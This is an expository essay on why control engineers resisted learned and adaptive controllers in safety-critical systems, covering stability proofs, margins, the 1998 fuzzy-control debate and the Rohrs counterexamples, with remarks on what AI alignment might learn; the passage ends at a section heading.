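# Why control engineers resisted learned models in safety-critical systems, and what AI alignment can learn from it

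## Feedback control, learned models and the question of acceptance

Control engineering is the discipline of steering physical systems by feedback. An autopilot that holds an aircraft level is a control system, and so is the thermostat in a house. Since the 1950s control engineers have also designed controllers that learn, which means that they fit part of the controller's behaviour to data instead of deriving all of it from equations. For most of that time they have kept such controllers away from places where a failure could kill someone. Companies that build artificial intelligence now make a similar decision whenever they release a large neural network whose workings they cannot fully explain, and that gives the engineers' reasons an interest outside engineering. (Some AI safety researchers use the word "control" for methods of containing AI models they do not trust. That is a separate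 subject.)

### The closed loop

Cruise control in a car is a simple example of feedback control. Engineers call the car the *plant*, their general word for the physical system they want to control. The *controller* is the software that reads the speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and opens or closes the throttle. The throttle changes the speed, and the new speed determines the next throttle setting, so plant and controller form a *closed loop*. If the driver wedged the throttle in one position, the loop would be open, and the car would slow down when it climbed a hill.

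Feedback is attractive because it works even with a poor description of the plant. In their textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) simulate a car whose driver raises the requested speed from 25 to 30 metres per second. They vary the car's mass between 1,000 and 3,000 kilograms without changing the controller, and in every case the car reaches the new speed within about five seconds.

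The drawback is that feedback can make a stable plant unstable, as when a microphone and loudspeaker howl because the amplification is too high. The same can happen to the car. Suppose, for simplicity, that the controller reads the speed once a second, and that the car is stable by itself: with the throttle fixed, any error in the speed shrinks by a tenth each second. If the controller takes off half of each error it reads, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 of the error is left a second later, and the car settles faster than it would alone. If it takes off two and a half times the error, the factor is 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6. A car going 1 metre per second too fast is then going 1.6 too slow a second later, then 2.56 too fast, then about 4.1 too slow. The errors grow because each correction, though in the right direction, is too strong for a reading that is up to a second old.

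### Stability and how engineers prove it

In the short definition on Caltech's companion page to the textbook, a loop is stable when "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". Engineers usually also want the error to die away after the disturbance has passed.

Take the simplest plant that needs a controller. Let x be the error, x' the rate at which it changes, and u the controller's action, with

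x' = x + u.

If u is zero, the error grows in proportion to its size, much as a broom balanced on a palm tips faster the further it leans. The error doubles about every 0.7 seconds. If u = −3x instead, the closed loop becomes x' = x − 3x = −2x, and the error shrinks to about 14 per cent of its size in one second.

Here anyone can check the result by solving the equation. Most nonlinear plants have equations that nobody can solve explicitly, so engineers use a method developed by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A *Lyapunov function* V is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path the closed loop can take. If such a function exists, the loop must settle at its resting point, as a pendulum with friction settles at the bottom of its swing. In the example, V = x²/2 works. Its rate of change is x · x' = x · (−2x)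 = −2x², which is negative for every x except zero. This proves, without solving the equation, that the loop is stable from any starting point.

Many such proofs hold only in a limited region. Åström and Murray work through the system x' = 2/(1 + x) − x, which has a resting point at x = 1. Writing z for the distance from that point and again taking V = z²/2, they show that V falls as long as z stays within 2 of zero. The system has another resting point at x = −2, which is three units away and outside the region the proof covers. A careful engineer therefore states the region along with the proof. A less mathematical version of this is the *operating domain*, the stated range of conditions in which someone claims a system is safe.

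The calculation with u = −3x also assumed that the plant was exactly x' = x + u. Suppose the true plant is x' = ax + u, and the designer took a to be 1. The same controller then gives x' = (a − 3)x, and V changes at the rate (a − 3)x², so the loop is stable only while a is below 3. At a = 3 an error neither grows nor shrinks, and at 3.5 it grows without limit. The designer can therefore underestimate a by anything less than 2 and still have a stable loop. This allowance is the *stability margin*, which is how far the plant may differ from its model before the closed loop becomes unstable. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides by Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, lists some of the differences that margins have to cover on an aeroplane, including dents, paint, dirt on the surfaces and the distribution of weight.

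A stronger controller tolerates a wider range of a, since u = −10x would keep the loop stable for any a below 10. But it can also make the loop unstable if the real plant has *unmodeled dynamics*, behaviour that the designer's model leaves out. If a is 1 again and the controller's action passes through two lags of a tenth of a second each, perhaps a valve and the motor that moves it, a standard test shows that the loop is stable only for gains (the number multiplying −x) between 1 and about 16. A gain of 3 can increase by a factor of 5.4, which engineers call the gain margin, before it reaches the upper limit. At a gain of 17 the error oscillates more and more widely, although the one-line model still predicts that it will vanish.

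Åström and Murray suggest a gain margin of 2 to 5 and a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees. The phase margin measures how much extra lag the loop tolerates. They also show why the two margins should be considered together. One of their examples has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees but still oscillates badly, because a modest combined change in gain and lag would bring it to the edge of instability.

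### Learned models, frozen and adapting

All these proofs and margins start from equations for the plant. A *learned model* replaces some of those equations, or the controller itself, with a function fitted to data.

The most common kind of learned model today is the neural network, which is made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples or score well on some measure. A network with thousands of weights can approximate complicated functions, but usually no single weight corresponds to anything an engineer could look up, such as the drag of a wing.

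A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. An engineer who fitted one to the drag on a car, measured at 10, 20 and 30 metres per second, would get a narrow band of uncertainty at 21 and a wide one at 60. The width of the band depends on the engineer's assumption about how smoothly drag varies with speed, so the band can be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

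A learned model is easier to assure if its training stops before it goes into use. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), therefore separates "learned" from "learning" AI. Developers train a learned system offline and then freeze it, so evaluators have one fixed object to examine, and each retrained version has to go through safety assurance again. A learning system keeps changing in operation. Nobody can qualify every version of it, so the assurance has to cover the learning process, which the FAA still treats as a research topic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and will not accept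 even those in the two most critical classes of component.

The objection to a frozen model is mostly about how it behaves outside its training conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe a plant that changes in a way nobody anticipated after engineers have extensively trained a neural-network controller for it. They consider such a control loop highly prone to bursts, which are short spells of very large error, and say that analyzing it is an open problem.

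Online learning raises a different worry, one much older than modern neural networks. In *adaptive control*, the controller changes its own parameters while it runs. For the plant x' = ax + u, a designer who does not know a can use u = −kx and let the gain k rise at the rate x², so that k climbs as long as there is any error. In the ideal model this drives x to zero for any constant a, as a Lyapunov function that includes both x and k proves. But k never comes down. If gusts keep disturbing the plant, k keeps climbing, and a margin computed for a gain of 3 gives no protection. On a plant with the two lags described earlier, the loop goes unstable once k passes about 16.

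A controller that must learn about its plant while keeping it safe also faces a conflict, which Annaswamy and Fradkov trace to Feldbaum's 1960 work on "dual control". It has to probe the plant to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it safe, and too much of either undermines the other. Rushby describes three difficulties for certification. The adaptation mechanism and the ordinary controller share one job and can interfere with each other. Engineers cannot verify stability against a model in advance if the system learns the model in flight. The software is also no longer the kind of fixed algorithm that certification guidelines are written for. Rushby thinks advanced control theory could overcome the first two difficulties, but does not say the same of the third.

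### What someone must show

A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or seriously injure people. *Certification* is an authority's formal confirmation that a system meets set safety requirements, and an *acceptance criterion* is what must be shown before a system may be used. A criterion for the small plant above is easy to write. It requires a model, a Lyapunov function, the region where that function decreases, and a margin larger than the likely error in the model. Real aircraft need far more, including flight tests and software checks. The FAA notes that conventional assurance in aviation also assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. The designer of a large neural network can explain how it was trained, but generally cannot explain what each weight is for.

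*AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, currently a very large neural network from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The developer normally fixes the weights before release, so in the FAA's terms the model is closer to learned AI than to learning AI. But nobody has an equation for the plant, which would have to include the people who use the model and every computer system it can reach. Despite this large difference, control engineers and AI developers both face the question of what someone must show before people may use a system that nobody fully understands.

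Control engineers have long studied controllers that learn, but they resisted using them where a failure could kill people. Annaswamy and Fradkov count about 15 textbooks, hundreds of surveys and thousands of research publications on adaptive control over seven decades, and they list uses in cement mills, glass furnaces, ships' autopilots and unmanned aircraft. More recently, the tutorial *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) brings together adaptive control and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). It states that machine learning in new settings must come with the guarantees usual in control theory, "as failures could be catastrophic". *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) proves stability for two classes of nonlinear system under a controller that combines the two methods, and describes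 this as a first step.

Annaswamy and Fradkov's survey supplies most of the early dates in the history, and aviation's regulators and standards bodies most of the recent ones:

- 1957: Drenick and Shahbender define an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.
- 1958: Whitaker and colleagues publish the "MIT rule", which adjusts a controller's parameters in the direction that reduces the error.
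- 1960: Feldbaum sets out dual control.
- 1966: Parks is among several researchers who rebuild adaptive control on Lyapunov functions, because the MIT rule can cause instability.
- 1967: An X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller crashes and its pilot dies.
- 1982: Rohrs and colleagues show that unmodeled dynamics can defeat adaptive controllers that have stability proofs.
- 1991: Narendra and Parthasarathy publish early work on neural networks for nonlinear control.
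- 1992: Sutton and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a form of adaptive optimal control.
- 2019: SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two standards bodies, date their joint committee on AI in aircraft to this year.
- 2021: The joint committee publishes a statement of concerns about existing certification methods.
- 2024: The FAA publishes its roadmap.
- 2025: EASA opens a consultation on AI trustworthiness on 10 November, by the date in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).
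- 2026: EASA tells a meeting of aviation directors that it wants evidence of safe performance within a declared operational domain.

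## What control engineers said for and against learned controllers

In April 1990 the *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* published a special issue of eleven articles on neural networks. The issue's editor, the control theorist Panos Antsaklis, wrote a friendly introduction, *Neural Networks in Control Systems*. He argued that engineers had to control increasingly complicated plants while knowing less about them in advance, so a tool that could learn was a natural next step. He wrote that "the jury is still out" on neural networks, and expected the profession to accept them if they solved problems that had been impossible or very difficult, and to drop them as a fad if they did not.

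In one of the articles, Nguyen and Widrow trained a network to back a trailer truck up to a loading dock. In another, Sanner and Akin used networks to hold an underwater robot level. The robot behaved as their simulations had predicted, but they found that a single ordinary processor could take unacceptably long to compute each action. Kraft and Campagna ran a neural controller and two conventional adaptive controllers on the same simple plant, a kind of comparison Antsaklis considered necessary.

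He had printed the articles without complete proofs, and joked that the authors took full responsibility for their claims. But he ended by insisting that engineers study neural networks with "mathematical rigor in the tradition of our discipline". Several of the strongest advocates of neural networks agreed with this condition.

### The advocates' case

A month earlier, Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990), in *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, had shown in simulation how a network could stand in for missing equations. One of their plants produces its next output y from its last two outputs and the control action u:

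y(k+1) = f(y(k), y(k−1)) + u(k)

The controller does not know the function f. If it did, it could subtract f and put the desired behaviour in its place, by choosing

u(k) = −f(y(k), y(k−1)) + 0.6y(k) + 0.2y(k−1) + r(k),

where r is the command. The gap e between the plant and the desired response would then follow e(k+1) = 0.6e(k) + 0.2e(k−1), which dies away. Narendra and Parthasarathy trained a network N to imitate f and used N in the formula instead. The difference f − N stays in the loop as an error, so the controller is only as good as the network.

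With a network trained beforehand, the plant followed its commands well. It also stayed under control when learning and control began together and the computer updated both at every step. When the computer updated them only every tenth step, the output grew without limit. In another example, the output error shrank towards zero while the control action, u, grew without limit. That plant responded to u(k) + 1.1u(k−1), a sum that stays at zero if u changes sign and grows in size by 10% at every step. An engineer who watched only the output would have thought the controller was working until a real motor or valve reached its limit.

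Narendra and Parthasarathy still expected their methods to find wide application. They also listed their assumptions about the plants, for example that outputs stay bounded for the inputs in question, and admitted that few methods existed for checking such assumptions on nonlinear systems in general. They called it essential to find rules that adjust the weights while keeping the loop stable.

Robert Stengel, a Princeton professor who had helped design the manual attitude control of the Apollo lunar module, made the case for learned controllers in aircraft in *Toward Intelligent Flight Control* (Stengel, 1993). He valued neural networks because they can be very fast, handle many variables at once and learn from experience. He did not think learning was always desirable in flight, since a controller that adapts too quickly may mistake a gust for a change in the aircraft. He asked, without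 answering, whether people who accept that human pilots make mistakes should also accept a machine that is equally likely to make one. He called certifiability critical to success but said that he would not cover it.

In *New Designs for Universal Stability in Classical Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Werbos, a program director at the US National Science Foundation, wrote that many people thought nobody should use neural controllers in the real world without firm, unconditional stability theorems. He objected that conventional adaptive controllers lacked such theorems too, at least for a controller that needs little enough computation to run in real time on any controllable linear plant with unknown coefficients. This is a fair charge of a double standard, but Werbos's own findings also showed that the sceptics were right to ask for proof. When he examined the reinforcement-learning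 designs he favoured, he found, to his surprise, that they did not always settle on the right weights, even for a linear plant without noise. He proposed modified versions and said that someone still had to prove the whole system stable.

Werbos argued more radically that the demand for a guarantee was itself misconceived. In *Neural Networks for Control*, a paper from the early 2000s addressed to control theorists, he wrote that the world is uncertain, so nobody can give a 100 per cent guarantee that bad events are impossible. He thought many users would rather minimise the probability of an accident in a realistic simulation than have an iron-clad guarantee that applies only if the world is "simple and linear". He regarded stability theory as one important strand of research among several.

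The weak point of this argument is the simulation, which is also a model and can be wrong. Werbos himself had reported an example in *Neural Networks for Flight Control*, written for a 1994 NASA workshop. In simulation, a learning controller meant to save a damaged aircraft readapted within two seconds of the damage, but in later wind-tunnel tests it took between ten seconds and a minute, which could easily be too long.

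Werbos thought that formal proofs were not central to using a learned controller on a damaged aircraft, because even a 50 per cent success rate would be much better than the existing chance of survival. That seems right for an aircraft that will otherwise crash, but it doesn't justify putting the same controller in charge of an undamaged airliner, where the alternative is a conventional autopilot that almost never fails.

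### The 1998 debate over fuzzy control

Control engineers' best-documented dispute over controllers designed without a mathematical model of the system was about fuzzy control. A fuzzy controller follows rules such as "if the water is rather dirty, wash somewhat longer", where "rather dirty" can be true to a degree. It applies each rule to the degree that its condition is true and blends the results into one action. Fuzzy control is a parallel to learned control rather than an example of it, because its rules usually came from people, not data. But it also did without a mathematical model, and its advocates met many of the same objections.

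In December 1998, Michael Athans and Lotfi Zadeh debated at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading research meeting in the field. Athans was known for his work on optimal control and had co-authored the 1982 Rohrs paper on adaptive controllers. Zadeh had introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. The two were close friends, and Zadeh had sat on Athans's thesis committee. *Some Crisp Thoughts on the Fuzzy versus Conventional Control Debate* (Abramovitch, 1999) is a detailed account by a Hewlett-Packard engineer who helped prepare the event.

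Each speaker had fifteen minutes to open and three to close. Between the speeches, four panellists asked questions, with two minutes for each answer and one for each rebuttal. Karl Åström, co-author of the textbook *Feedback Systems*, and Gene Franklin represented conventional control. Reza Langari and Dimitar Filev represented fuzzy control.

Athans argued that the original fuzzy controllers used rules written without an explicit model, so little could be said about their performance or stability. The rules also copied a human operator, and he thought control theory existed because people were often poor controllers. Later designs used fuzzy logic to blend several conventional controllers, then looked for a Lyapunov function to prove the combined system stable. Athans considered this ad hoc and thought the fuzzy logic added little to controllers that already worked well. He said that most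 ordinary methods of switching between controllers did better.

Zadeh disagreed with this description of fuzzy control. He said that engineers in his field, like computer scientists, were happy with a solution that worked many, many times, and accepted that it might not work in every situation. He wanted control engineers to think less about holding a quantity at a set value and more about whole tasks that people do, such as parking a car. When he pointed to the growing number of papers on fuzzy control, Athans called them "a waste of human effort".

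Åström told Zadeh that he found it mysterious to design a controller without a model, and asked whether Zadeh really believed that one could develop effective control systems without differential equations. Zadeh answered that there was a model, a fuzzy one in the designer's head, and that he saw fuzzy control as an addition to conventional methods. In saying this, Zadeh conceded part of Athans's point. A model in someone's head may be good enough to park a car, but no colleague can check it or work out a stability margin from it.

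Franklin asked Athans an equally awkward question when he invited him to compare the hype around fuzzy control with the hype in the 1960s around linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a method of computing the best controller for a linear plant with random noise. The audience laughed, because Athans had become famous in the field that LQG belonged to. After some hesitation, Athans said that the hype had been a necessary step and that engineers had since dealt with the early problems. He seemed unwilling to allow fuzzy control the same time to mature. He might have defended the difference by saying that LQG starts from equations, so critics can find its flaws mathematically, but Abramovitch does not report him doing so.

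Abramovitch thought each man had argued from cases that were sure to support him. Athans stuck to problems that conventional control already solved, where it did perform better than fuzzy control. But fuzzy controllers were spreading through washing machines and vacuum cleaners, which had never had feedback before, so almost any feedback improved them greatly. Conventional engineers had dismissed these as toy problems and left the market to others.

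Zadeh's standard suits a washing machine, since a bad wash does little harm. In Abramovitch's account, neither speaker proposed a standard for a controller whose failure could kill someone.

### Gaussian processes and reinforcement learning

After about 2000, some control researchers began to use Gaussian processes to model plants. Åström's complaint about missing models hardly applies to them, because a Gaussian process is itself a model, and its predictions come with uncertainty bands. Control engineers might therefore have received them more warmly, but the editorials and debates discussed here don't show whether they did, because none of them covers Gaussian processes. The lack of a well-known dispute is only weak evidence that engineers accept the method, since it could also mean that few of them have had to decide whether to use it.

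By 2018, reinforcement learning had produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. Benjamin Recht, who works on machine learning and optimisation at Berkeley, wrote in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that no control engineer could fail to be impressed. He described the reinforcement learning and control communities as "practically disjoint" although they worked on the same problems. He wanted reinforcement learning to move into self-driving cars and agile robots, and argued that its methods would have to be safe and reliable to do so, and that control engineers had the tools to help.

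Recht's main evidence came from a deliberately simple test, the linear quadratic regulator. The plant is linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and the controller has to keep both the error and the control effort small. An engineer who knows A and B can calculate the best controller exactly, so the problem is a good benchmark. Recht hid A and B from the learner and compared two approaches. A model-based learner feeds in random actions, estimates A and B from the response, and designs a controller as if the estimates were true. A model-free learner improves its controller by trial and reward, without estimating A and B.

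Recht found that, on a linear plant, the model-free methods then popular were "considerably less effective" than model-based ones in both theory and practice. This test favours model-based methods, since a linear model fits a linear plant perfectly. He found the same pattern in some harder nonlinear problems, though that does not show that it holds everywhere.

Recht maintained this position in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook he wrote with Moritz Hardt. They connect reinforcement learning to Feldbaum's dual control and recommend "Respect the Unstable", a lecture by the control engineer Gunter Stein, to readers who want to understand robustness.

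In May 2019 Recht and Ali Jadbabaie of MIT opened the first conference on Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC). According to its website, quoted in Nuit Blanche's *Saturday Morning Videos* (2019), control theory was firmly rooted in model-based design, and data would require "rethinking of the foundations of our discipline". The L4DC (2019) programme included Manfred Morari, a senior figure in industrial control, and a talk by Angela Schoellig on safety guarantees for learning-based control. The conference became annual, and the call for papers for the *7th Annual Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference* (L4DC, 2025) included safe reinforcement learning and safe adaptive control among its topics.

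This differs greatly from the talk of donkeys and Ferraris, but most people who attend such a conference already find the subject promising. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, by researchers from both fields (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), still describes a "significant gap" between the two. They propose combining the methods and test this on a simulated running robot. Reinforcement learning chooses the movements, and a conventional adaptive controller makes each joint follow them even when the joint's dynamics change.

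### Four separate objections

Over these three decades, critics, and often advocates, raised four objections to controllers that are not derived from equations. The objections are easy to confuse, but answering one may not answer the others.

The best-known objection is the lack of a stability proof. Narendra and Parthasarathy's runaway simulation shows why this matters. It used the same plant and method as the successful runs and changed only the interval between updates, so an engineer could not have predicted the failure from those runs.

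Another complaint was that advocates compared their controllers with weak alternatives. In *Some Crisp Thoughts on Fuzzy Logic*, a talk four years before the debate, Abramovitch (1994) pointed out that most papers on fuzzy control made the comparison with a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The fuzzy controller often had extra sensors, and he had yet to see a paper that stated how often the controller took measurements.

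One of Abramovitch's examples was a refrigerator that used 29 per cent less energy than the US standard required. The manufacturer had started from a model that was already 20 per cent better than the standard, and fuzzy logic accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent. He compared claims that credited fuzzy logic with the whole saving to baking one potato in an ordinary oven and another in a microwave with a fuzzy controller, then crediting fuzzy logic because the second potato cooked faster. He proposed a fair test in which both sides use the same plant, sensors, sampling rate and processor, and only the code differs.

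The third objection concerns rare cases, and Stengel, an advocate, explained it best. An aircraft spends nearly all its time in normal flight, so a network that learns in the air gets almost no data on stalls and spins, and new training may overwrite what it had learned about them. Average accuracy can hide this problem. If spins take up less than a thousandth of flying time, a network can be right 99.9 per cent of the time and wrong throughout every spin. Stengel suggested training the network on extreme conditions beforehand and building it from units that respond only to nearby inputs, so that learning in one region would affect the others less. He warned that smooth behaviour between training points does not guarantee accuracy.

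Finally, critics objected that nobody could trace the design. At the 1998 debate, Franklin asked whether fuzzy control was just a kind of programming language for a scheme the designer already had in mind. Athans agreed, and said he could see no set procedure for getting from a problem to a fuzzy controller. Langari pointed out that people can at least read fuzzy rules. Neural networks are harder to read. Stengel noted that training runs with different starting points can produce different weights but identical outputs, so a reviewer who asks why a weight has its value may learn only that training happened to end there. A stability proof would not tell the reviewer which requirement each part of the design serves.

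### Three explanations of the resistance

These were the reasons engineers gave in public. Debates and editorials are good evidence of which arguments respected people were prepared to defend and when they first made them, but much weaker evidence of why a manager at an aircraft company turned down a neural network. Few people will say in public that they fear a lawsuit or a loss of status, and debate organisers pick speakers who disagree. At least three explanations for the resistance fit the public record.

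The engineers may have reasoned well about evidence. They had a method that gave them a proof and a margin, the new methods gave them neither, and a mistake could kill people. The advocates' behaviour supports this, since Narendra, Parthasarathy and Werbos all looked for stability results. If this explanation is right, resistance should be stronger where failure would do more harm, and engineers should drop an objection once someone has answered it.

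Control engineers may also have been defending their professional standing. Control theory takes years to learn, and advocates of fuzzy control promised that a few common-sense rules would do. Athans complained that these advocates lured students into control with simple rules, and compared this to teaching someone to use a stethoscope and letting them think they were a brain surgeon. But he granted that fuzzy control might do for simple problems and objected mainly to its use in demanding feedback loops, which fits the first explanation better. Zadeh was hardly an outsider, and Antsaklis devoted an issue of the profession's own magazine to neural networks. If status was the main motive, we would expect engineers to resist outsiders' methods even in low-stakes products such as washing machines, find new objections when the old ones fail, and object less once insiders adopt the methods.

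The third possible explanation for the resistance is rules and liability, whatever engineers thought of the arguments. Werbos reported that a speaker from NASA's Dryden flight research centre said at the 1994 workshop that a design with a fixed controller would be much easier to certify for flight than one that learned in real time. If this explanation is right, resistance should be strongest where an authority has to approve the controller or a court might blame the company, and it should ease when the rules change, even if the evidence stays the same.

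The explanations make different predictions in some situations:

| Situation | Sound reasoning | Professional standing | Rules and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is cheap and nobody has to approve the controller | Quick adoption | Resistance if outsiders promote the method | Quick adoption |
| Failure could kill, but approval and lawsuits are unlikely obstacles | Caution | Depends on who promotes the method | Adoption |
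| A new proof or test answers an objection | Engineers drop the objection | Critics find another | Little change until the rules change |
| Regulators relax a rule without new evidence | Caution continues | Little change | Adoption rises |

More than one of these explanations may be true, and they can be hard to separate. Engineers help write certification rules, so a company that rejects a learned controller because of a rule may be acting on an engineer's sound reasoning from decades before. The best evidence comes from dangerous plants where no authority has to approve the control software. If engineers were cautious there too, rules alone cannot explain their caution.

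## Counterexamples that changed what control engineers asked of a proof

Critics of learned controllers asked for stability proofs, but the history of adaptive control shows that a correct proof can also mislead. By 1980, several groups had proved their adaptive controllers stable. In 1982, a doctoral student at MIT simulated the same controllers on plants with a little extra lag, and the controllers became unstable.

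### The MIT rule and its replacement

Whitaker and colleagues published the MIT rule in 1958, when engineers wanted autopilots that would adjust themselves as an aircraft changed speed and altitude. The controller contains a *reference model*, a few equations for how the aircraft should respond, and it compares the real response with the model's. The rule then changes each controller parameter θ at the rate

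θ' = −γ · e · (∂e/∂θ).

Here e is the gap between the aircraft and the model, γ sets the speed of adaptation, and ∂e/∂θ is how fast e changes as θ increases. If e is positive and a larger θ would increase it, θ goes down.

The rule's weakness is that it keeps changing θ before the plant has finished responding to earlier changes. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the rule can cause instability, especially when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, attributed the rule's popularity to its being "ready-made, but heuristically based", and warned that even quite simple systems could become unstable for certain inputs. This was a new kind of problem, because a fixed linear controller on a linear plant is either stable or unstable whatever the pilot commands, while an adaptive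 controller could pass a test with one command and fail with another.

Lindorff and Carroll, in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, credit Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first adaptation rules derived from a Lyapunov function. The method is easy to see on the plant x' = ax + u, where the designer does not know a. Let the reference model be x_m' = −3x_m + r, where r is the command, and let the controller be u = r − kx. If k had the value a + 3, which we can call k\*, the plant would match the model exactly. For any other k, the gap e = x − x_m follows

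e' = −3e − (k − k\*)x.

Now take V = e²/2 + (k − k\*)²/2, which includes the error in the parameter as well as the error in the output. Its rate of change is

V' = −3e² + (k − k\*)(k' − xe).

The designer does not know k\* and so cannot calculate the last term, but can cancel it by choosing k' = xe. That leaves V' = −3e², so V never rises, and the error goes to zero for any constant a and any bounded command. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that the MIT rule accounts for only the part of V that contains e.

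V stops falling whenever e is zero, whatever the value of k. So the proof shows that the plant will follow the model, but not that k will ever reach k\*, a limitation that became important later.

### What the proofs assumed

In this example the controller can measure everything about the plant. Usually it can measure only an output. Between 1978 and 1980, Narendra, Valavani, Morse, Goodwin and others extended the stability proofs to that case. Their proofs needed several assumptions, the most important of which concerns the plant's relative degree.

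Engineers write a linear plant as a fraction in s, where s stands for "the rate of change of". The fraction 2/(s + 1) is shorthand for y' + y = 2u, where u is the controller's action and y is the output. The plant's *poles* are the values of s that make the denominator zero, and its *zeros* are the values that make the numerator zero. The *relative degree* is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. It roughly counts the stages of gradual build-up between the controller's action and the output. A car's engine force changes its acceleration at once but its speed only gradually, so the relative degree from force to speed is one. If the throttle valve also takes time to open, the relative degree from throttle command to speed is two. Each extra stage can delay fast signals by up to another 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle.

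The proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree exactly, an upper limit on its number of poles, and whether a positive control action pushes the output up or down. They also required stable zeros, which rules out plants like the one in Narendra and Parthasarathy's simulation, where the control action grew without limit while the output looked fine. The basic proofs left out disturbances.

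One of these assumptions turned out to be unnecessary. Morse had conjectured that no controller could stabilise x' = ax + bu without knowing the sign of b, and Nussbaum disproved this in 1983, according to *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois. The assumption about relative degree was a more serious problem. In his 1982 MIT thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs objected that real plants always contain fast unmodeled dynamics and small delays, so the number of poles has no upper limit. If that is right, no real plant meets the theorems' conditions.

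### An optimal design with no guaranteed margin

Control engineers already had a recent example of sound mathematics producing a fragile controller. If a controller can measure a plant's whole state, the standard optimal design (the linear quadratic regulator) guarantees a phase margin of 60 degrees and a gain margin of 2. LQG control adds a filter that estimates the state from noisy measurements, and nobody knew what margins it guaranteed until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it guarantees none.

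Doyle's example is a plant with two state variables. Let m be the true strength of the control action divided by the strength the designer assumed, so that m = 1 if the designer was right. The loop is unstable whenever m is greater than 1 + 1/(df), where

d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

The penalty the designer puts on errors is q, and σ is the strength of the random disturbance the design allows for. An actuator 6 per cent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable when q and σ are both 1, and one only 0.7 per cent stronger does so when both are 100. Larger values can make the margin arbitrarily small. Doyle noted that engineers had often thought of raising q and σ as a way to make a design less sensitive.

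He concluded that engineers could still use LQG but had to test the margins of each design, as users of older methods already did. That advice works for a fixed controller, but an adaptive controller changes as it runs, so it may lose a margin that was good when tested.

### The Rohrs simulations

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) contains the best-known counterexample. The four critics were insiders, including Lena Valavani, who had co-written one of the 1978 stability proofs, and Michael Athans, who later debated Zadeh.

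In their simulations, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1). The true plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor, the unmodeled part, behaves much like two lags of about a fifteenth of a second each and has almost no effect on slow signals. The controller is u = k_r·r − k_y·y. It starts with k_r = 1.14 and k_y = 0.65 and adapts both gains to make the output follow the reference model 3/(s + 3). The starting values are very safe if they stay fixed. By the standard stability test, the true loop remains stable with k_y fixed as high as about 17, or 26 times its starting value.

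The command was r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, a constant plus an oscillation of about two and a half cycles per second. At that frequency the plant and its controller together lag by 180 degrees, so the output goes down as the command goes up. The oscillation in the output and the two gains grew steadily at first, but within 20 seconds the loop became violently unstable. At that point, both gains still had values that would have been safe in a fixed controller.

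Rohrs and colleagues then tried r = 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t. This oscillation was slightly larger but half as fast, with a lag of 133 degrees, and they saw no instability.

### Why the adaptation law has infinite gain

The rule k' = xe multiplies the error e by a signal x from the loop and adds up the result over time to get the parameter k. The controller then multiplies k by x to get its action. If e is a sin ωt and x is c sin ωt, their product is ac sin² ωt, which is never negative and averages ac/2, so k keeps growing. If a and c are both 0.1, k rises on average by 0.005 a second, or 18 in an hour, although neither oscillation grows.

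The gain of such an operation is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. Here the ratio has no upper limit, so the gain is infinite. Rohrs and colleagues proved this for a simple adaptive algorithm and found the same structure in all the others they examined, including Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator.

Infinite gain did no harm in the original proofs because they applied only when the rest of the loop never shifts a signal by more than 90 degrees. A loop with this property, called "positive real", stays stable however high the adaptation gain is. Two extra lags are enough to destroy the property. Engineers usually know that a plant responds weakly at high frequencies, but they know very little about its lag there. With a fixed controller, a weak response is enough for stability because they can keep the gain low. In an adaptive loop, the gain can grow until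 it makes up for any weakness in the response, and at a lag of 180 degrees each correction reinforces the error.

### Drift behind a settled output

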